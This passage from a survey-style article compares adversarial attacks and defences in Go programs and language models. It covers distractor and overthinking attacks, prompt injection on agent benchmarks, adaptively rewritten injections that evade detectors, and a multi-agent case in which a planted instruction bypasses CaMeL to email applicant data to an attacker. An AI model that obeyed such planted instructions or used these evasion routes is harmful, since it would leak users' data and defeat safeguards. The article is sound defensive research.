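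Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, got nearly the opposite result with very simple questions. In a typical prompt, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. The correct answer is always two. In another version, they add irrelevant Python code.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning. As the researchers asked it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% on the questions with probability statements and 80% on those with code. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the questions with probability statements, though it also wrote less reasoning than the other models. On the questions with code, it improved with more reasoning.

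DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distractors. For this result, the researchers sampled five answers to each question without fixing the reasoning length, then compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. A model that is already confused may write more, so this comparison can't show that length caused the errors. R1 didn't show the same drop when the researchers set its reasoning budget. The evidence that reasoning itself does harm is therefore stronger for Claude, whose accuracy fell when the researchers changed the budget.

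In their written reasoning, the models returned to the distractors after considering the simple answer, and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This is diversion by the definition used here, since the extra tokens went to irrelevant material. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder tasks, where models wrote more reasoning and became less accurate the more a distractor resembled the question. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning, so the resemblance seems to have caused the increase.

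Lee and colleagues also spent more computation by giving models tools and having them work in several steps. This raised accuracy on clean inputs but lowered it when the inputs contained distractors. An early mistake could carry over into later steps, and the models sometimes responded to irrelevant text by retrieving more of it.

Gema and colleagues ran another test that separates misjudgement from distraction. They wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. One described the chance of a shared birthday among the people in a room, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. If distraction had been the main problem, more irrelevant text should have lowered accuracy.

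### When extra processing helps

The results of Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI can be reconciled with those of Gema and colleagues. In the main OpenAI tests, the prompt told the model exactly which text to ignore, so longer reasoning gave the model more chances to notice and apply that rule. Gema and colleagues gave no such rule, and a model that assumed everything in the prompt was there for a reason could use the extra tokens to look for that reason. Most of the OpenAI attacks were also orders, so the results are better evidence of how well models resist following unwanted orders than of how well they resist distraction.

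Putting Gema and colleagues' distractors inside a block that the model is told to ignore would test this explanation. If longer reasoning then stopped lowering Claude's accuracy, the missing boundary was probably the problem. Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on GSM-IC, an older test that adds one irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem, so the kind of distractor also matters.

In Go, extra search often restored the moves that Lan and colleagues' added stones had hidden. It can correct even a misjudgement if it follows the line of play far enough, because the rules determine the winner at the end of the game. A language model's reasoning has no equivalent endpoint. The model can reason for thousands of tokens from a mistaken assumption without producing anything that contradicts it, unless the prompt supplies a clear rule or a fact to check against.

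Examples can supply such facts. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned more, it gave less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress, which were poorer predictors. Adding 16 examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this at every reasoning length.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. It found that reasoning greatly improved robustness in models that were already fairly robust and improved it less in others. This suggests that retraining and extra computation should work better together than either does alone.

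### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the loop attack was under way. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of the attack. The original attacker's win rate against the retrained program fell to 0%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used. The attacker's win rate rose to 92% with only a slight variation on the old strategy. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

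Their second defence was an arms race with nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself. With 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, but the next attacker usually learned to beat it.

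The table shows how the defended programs did against attackers trained specifically to beat them. It includes a third defence, a network with a different architecture. The second column gives the computation used to train the attacker, including earlier versions it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the program.

| Defence and attack | Attacker's computation | Attacker's wins, 512 visits | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, 65,536 visits |
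|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions (December 2023), new loop attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Loop positions (December 2023), two-stone attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Loop positions (May 2024), new loop attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| New architecture, new loop attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

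The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and search seems to help more after retraining. Sixteen times as much search cut the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version by 38 percentage points, while the original KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much for a drop of 25 points. The attackers were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the prediction that extra computation helps more on familiar positions.

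Retraining also weakened the program's play. After nine rounds, the defended program lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Blocking a known attack took much less computation than finding enough different attacks to train on.

All nine rounds produced variations on the loop attack. The attackers changed the size and position of the ring, or the small group inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, who can defend the same way each time by capturing the inner group before the opponent captures the ring. The network seems to have learned the particular shapes it saw in training but not this general defence.

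In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu similarly says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to them. The outcome of a fight between groups depends on their liberties, the size of their eyes, whether they share liberties, and sometimes on a third or fourth group. There are too many combinations to cover with examples, so KataGo can still misjudge a large enough ring in some settings.

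This is compatible with the high win rates in the table, because a program can judge nearly all loop positions correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that has learned to steer towards the rest. It also supports the view that the loop attack exploits misjudgement, since training changed how the network evaluates rings and the attacks that still worked relied on rings it hadn't learned to evaluate.

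### Retraining language models

In the distractor injection study, Zhang and colleagues trained four open models to ignore planted problems. They inserted the problems into ordinary prompts, collected answers from three stronger models and kept those that completed the original task. They first trained the four open models to imitate about 5,100 good answers, then used 1,500 pairs of answers to train them to prefer the good answer to the distracted one.

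The table compares accuracy under attack before and after both stages, averaged over mathematics, programming and logic decoys.

| Model | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after | Judging answers, before | Judging answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.5% | 57.8% | 5.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7% | 60.6% | 3.1% | 32.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2% | 55.1% | 2.4% | 15.2% |
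| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 39.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

Imitating good answers produced nearly all of the improvement, and training on the pairs alone did very little. Qwen-3-8B gained more than 50 points on both tasks and lost only about two points when there was no attack. It still scored only 57.8% under attack, compared with 82.1% without one. DeepSeek-Llama-8B improved much less and got slightly worse at judging answers. On following instructions, it gained about two points. The paper's summary reports a gain of about 40 points and a score of 56.6%, but the paper's results for the individual decoys average 18.9%.

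The defence may have made one model slower, which is the effect an attacker trying to waste its computation would want. With no attack, Phi-4-reasoning-mini wrote an average of 2,183 tokens on general-knowledge questions before training and 10,819 afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained models on kinds of decoy that were also in the training data, and only in the middle of the prompt. They didn't build new attacks against these models. Their result is therefore comparable to KataGo's success against the original loop attacker, before anyone retrained that attacker. The retrained models may have learned to keep to their task, or they may have learned to recognise these particular decoys and the orders that came with them. Testing the models against an attacker that rewrites the decoys and orders and keeps the versions that work would help show which.

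Lee and colleagues had much less success with imitation. They trained three models on questions with random or misleading text, and imitation usually lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. With hard distractors, imitation lowered Qwen3-4B's average score across 11 tests from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding the model for correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for quoting the useful source raised it to 33.4.

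The two studies trained models in different skills. Zhang and colleagues' models had to ignore a separate task that conflicted with the user's, and a model can learn to recognise that type of distraction. Lee and colleagues' models often had to tell a useful passage from a misleading one on the same subject. The extra reward for quoting the useful source targets this skill directly, and it reduced the share of reasoning that followed distractors. With hard distractors, however, it added only about two points in all three models. Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to generate the misleading text for training and testing, and they didn't test an adaptive attack either.

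### A Go network built on attention

If KataGo's error comes from how its convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, a different architecture might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, which uses attention and can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They estimate that the program reaches top human level at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

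A loop attacker trained against the new program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Amateurs can beat the original attacker, so it probably won those games by exploiting the same weakness. The new program also misjudged rings on a board of only 11 by 11 points.

These results are evidence against convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead, since a program that plays only opponents with the same weakness gets little pressure to correct it. The result is weaker evidence of how little computation an attacker needs to beat the new design, because training the attacker took more than four times as much computation as training the program. A much deeper transformer might also do better.

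### Attention designed to cancel noise

In language models, some designers have tried to reduce distraction by changing attention itself. *Differential Transformer* (2024) starts from the observation that ordinary transformers often give the right passage only a small share of attention and give too much to irrelevant text. Its solution is to compute two sets of attention weights and subtract one from the other:

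attention = softmax(A) − λ × softmax(B)

A and B are two sets of attention scores for the same text, and the model learns the value of λ. Anything that appears in both sets should partly cancel out, an idea taken from noise-cancelling headphones.

Suppose the first set gives the relevant passage a weight of 0.3 and seven irrelevant ones 0.1 each, while the second gives the relevant passage 0.1 and the others about 0.129 each. If λ is 0.5, subtracting half of the second set from the first leaves the relevant passage with 0.25 and each of the others with about 0.036. The relevant passage's share of the total weight rises from 30% to 50%.

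This works only if the two sets give the relevant passage different weights and the noise similar weights. Suppose one of the seven is a decoy with 40% of the weight in the first set and the same 12.9% in the second. After the subtraction, the decoy keeps about 0.34, still more than the relevant passage's 0.25. The design should therefore help more against dilution by ordinary text than against a decoy that looks relevant. It also doesn't remove the limit that Veličković and colleagues proved for softmax, since subtraction can't give a passage more weight than it had in the first set.

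*Differential Transformer* reports much higher attention on the correct answer and better use of long inputs. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that its own trained version needed significantly more computation and memory than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. *NDT* (2026) agrees that the design works well on language modelling and long inputs, but disputes that it works by cancelling noise. It proposes that the two sets of weights specialise in different aspects of the text, and so should be combined instead of subtracted.

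*Integral Transformer* (2025) also replaces the subtraction. It treats noise as random variation in the attention scores and averages several sets of scores before applying softmax. Averaging should cancel errors that raise a score in one set and lower it in another. A decoy that resembles the question would probably score highly in every set, so averaging would not lower its score.

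## Trials of filtering, detection and limits on action

A developer who can't retrain or redesign a model can still control what text reaches it and what it is allowed to do. These defences don't make the model harder to divert, so they work only if they keep the decoy out or limit the harm that follows.

### Removing irrelevant text

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) tested an early filter. Llama-2-70B-chat rewrote each prompt to keep only the relevant material, then answered from the rewritten version alone. On GSM-IC arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. Simply telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement.

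Filtering helped more with factual questions that included the user's opinion, such as a guess at the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82% that the model scored when the questions contained no opinion. When the model saw the original prompt alongside the rewritten one, it scored only 74.5%, so the opinion still did some harm even when the model also had a clean copy of the question.

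This method takes extra computation because the model has to write out the relevant text before it answers. If it wrongly removes something, that information is lost. Weston and Sukhbaatar also found that weaker models sometimes made copying mistakes.

The larger problem is that a filter has to recognise what is relevant, which is the same judgement that distractors interfere with. In the earlier question about where a film's director was born, the passage that gives the birthplace may not mention the film, so a filter that reads passages one at a time could discard it. A filter that keeps everything about directors and birthplaces would also keep the hard distractors. If the filter is a language model, a planted puzzle could waste its reasoning too.

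Text that is wrong but on topic is especially hard to neutralise. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems together with failed attempts at solving them. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a single failed attempt cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points on any of the four mathematics sets.

Labelling a failed attempt as wrong didn't restore accuracy. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions still resembled the failed one in structure. Having a model rewrite or filter the failed attempts partly restored accuracy, as did training it to start afresh after rejecting one. The failed attempts are closer to misleading evidence than to irrelevant text, so the result probably understates how well a filter would handle an unrelated paragraph about food.

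Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gain from filtering to the shorter text. For long inputs, they recommend keeping hard distractors out from the start. They suggest that a search system should retrieve fewer, more accurate passages, even if it misses some useful ones. Their experiments gave filtering an advantage because the researchers already knew which passages were hard distractors.

Filtering can also remove planted instructions. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks, such as paying bills and booking travel, in which an agent reads text that may contain an attacker's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared defences on these tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 60.9% of its users' tasks with no defence, 68% when a sanitizer cleaned the text that tools returned, and 32% with an injection detector.

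A detector can lower task completion by blocking useful text along with the attack. If it rejects a whole bill because of one planted sentence, the agent can't find out how much to pay. But some of the failures came from the benchmark. In one task, the planted text had replaced the bill's contents, so no filter could have recovered the amount.

### Detecting planted text

Detectors often look very good against a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks specifically for each of twelve published defences, which included detectors, special prompts and models trained to resist attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates for the majority were originally reported as near zero. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated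 attacks.

Their attackers had a lot of computation and, in some cases, detailed knowledge of the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, which uses a language model to rewrite an injection over six rounds and learns only how often each version succeeds. The table shows how often an agent running GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's order.

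| Defence | Fixed attack | Rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a text classifier | 0% | 28% |
| ProtectAI, a text classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions and also checks text with a model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the rewritten attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so all four gave some protection. But with PIGuard or ProtectAI, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. A low success rate can also be due to the model rather than the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

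The rewritten attacks worked best when the user let the text determine what to do. Against PIGuard, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything, such as a change to a given address, and in 54.2% of cases where the request was open-ended, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". In the open-ended cases, the user has asked the system to follow instructions in the data, so a detector can't reject text just for containing instructions. It has to work out which instructions the user would want followed.

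Detectors that measure attention don't depend directly on wording. Attention Tracker (AUROC of at least 0.97) and *Spectral Guardrails* (at least 0.90) scored well on existing test sets. To evade Attention Tracker, an attacker would have to write an order that the model follows while its attention stays on the user's instruction. An order that keeps referring back to that instruction might do this, but it would have to be tested in a new attack on the detector.

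These trials, like the success rates that developers publish for their products, mostly measure whether a model obeys injected instructions, so they provide little evidence about diversion. For example, a classifier trained to detect such instructions might not flag a planning puzzle inserted to distract the model.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, assumes that planted text will sometimes fool a model and restricts what can happen next. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools.

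Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email. It records that the contents are untrusted.
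3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against the user's security rules. If the address is already a trusted one, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains an order to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may accept the order, but it can't delete anything, and the program contains no step that deletes files. If the planted text instead gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may return that address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the check in step 4.

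In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the central guarantee as limiting the agent to actions in a plan that was fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it can't add a new branch, however persuasively it is worded.

### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL does not stop the quarantined model from being diverted. A planted puzzle could make the model reason for thousands of tokens before it returns Bob's correct address, and every security check would still pass. If the user asks for a summary of an email, a distractor could make the model leave out the most important sentence. The interpreter tracks where the summary came from but does not check its quality.

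*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related gap in CaMeL. CaMeL checks each action when the agent attempts it, so it has no natural way to require that something eventually happens, for example that a security agent resolves or escalates an incident before it finishes. The extension examines every path through the plan in advance and rejects plans that break such a rule. This can catch a missing step, but a plan with all the right steps can still produce a late or mistaken answer.

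Visual decoys can also get past the checks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. This raised token use to 1.88 times that of an undefended agent. An attack that altered pixels on the screen got past even the strongest set of extra checks, in which two models examined the page. The paper suggests that advertisers could use such attacks to steer agents to their products.

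The guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction and emailed the data to the attacker.

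One defense for multi-agent systems passes untrusted data between agents separately from instructions. On one test set, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time with each agent protected individually, and never with this defense. It also lowered task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance on ordinary tasks vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original result as blocking nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In a later run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, which may explain part of the shortfall. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of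 their ten defences overall, but it lowered ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

Turning off the security rules to recover those tasks is unsafe. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with the rules on, but task completion fell sharply. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Two other attacks succeeded because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model's plan was a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave the attacker control.

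Someone also has to write the rules and approve the exceptions. Willison worries that users who see too many approval requests will start accepting them all, which would make the check in step 4 useless.

### Forbidding an early pass in Go

Wang and colleagues limited KataGo's actions in a similar way to stop the pass attack. Their pass-alive rule lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are in territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. Ordinary code checks this condition, so the network's mistaken prediction that KataGo is winning can't end the game.

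The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. With 2,048 visits per move, the version with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it. The pass attack lost all 1,000 of its games against the version with the rule.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule in place, and it found the loop attack. This attacker won all 1,048 games when the protected program played without search and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

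The pass-alive rule works because the pass attack depends on KataGo making one particular move, a pass, at the wrong time. In the loop attack there is no single move to block, because KataGo loses by playing a long series of legal moves elsewhere, most of which would be fine if its ring were safe. A rule that made KataGo defend the ring would first need a way to detect that the ring was in danger, and the network misjudges that danger.

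CaMeL has the same limitation. A rule can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger because software can check the address, but it can't easily ensure that a summary is good, because checking a summary takes about as much understanding as writing one.

### Caps on reasoning tokens

A cap on reasoning tokens limits how many a planted puzzle can add. The puzzle in *OverThink* added about 7,300 reasoning tokens to the 160 that o1 usually used on a SQuAD question, so a cap of 800 would have prevented about 90% of the increase.

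But the same cap would have interrupted o1 on an ordinary murder mystery, which took it about 1,300 tokens with no attack. A cap loose enough for hard questions leaves plenty of room for a decoy on easy ones. A developer can set separate caps if the product handles predictable tasks, but a general assistant would have to estimate each question's difficulty in advance.

If a model works on the puzzle first, a cap could also stop it before it reaches the user's question, so the user would get no answer instead of a slow one. The attacker would waste less of the developer's money but do more harm to the user. The fixed search depth of Berliner's chess programs had a similar drawback.

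The trials of longer reasoning suggest that a tight cap on reasoning length would help Claude Opus 4 with simple counting questions but make the OpenAI models that Zaremba and colleagues tested easier to control with planted instructions. A cap would not help the models that Rodionov and colleagues studied, which already stopped reasoning too early.

A token cap would save some of the extra tokens that Lee and colleagues observed with hard distractors, but the model might still settle on the distractor before reaching the limit. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to run the same attacked questions with and without a cap and count wrong and missing answers as well as tokens.

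A cap is more useful if the system responds sensibly when it reaches the limit, for example by retrying the question without the fetched web page or telling the user which source caused the delay. In CaMeL, a cap on the quarantined model would keep a puzzle in one email from delaying the whole plan, but the system still wouldn't have Bob's address.

### Defences across the three settings

The table includes the defences from the previous section. "Failed" means that attackers who adapted to the defence regained a substantial success rate, even if the defence still gave some protection. "Untested" means that none of the trials described so far covers that combination. Most tests in the last column involved no attacker, so good results there don't show that a defence would withstand an attack.

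| Defence | Game-playing programs | Language models reading planted text | Language models with long or cluttered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | Tested: helped against added stones. Failed under adaptive attack (loop attack) | Tested: helped against some adaptive attacks | Tested: mixed results |
| Retraining | Failed under adaptive attack | Failed under adaptive attack | Tested: mixed results |
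| New architecture or altered attention | Failed under adaptive attack | Tested: a trained attacker succeeded in up to 10% of attempts | Tested: some gains |
| Filtering or altering the input | Tested: reordering recent moves gave partial protection | Failed under adaptive attack | Tested: partial recovery |
| Detection | Untested | Text classifiers failed under adaptive attack. Attention-based detectors tested on existing attacks | Untested |
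| Limits on action | Failed under adaptive attack (pass-alive rule) | Tested: CaMeL held for one agent with its rules on. Failed across several agents | Untested |
| Caps on processing | Untested as a defence | Untested | Tested indirectly: less reasoning helped on some simple questions |
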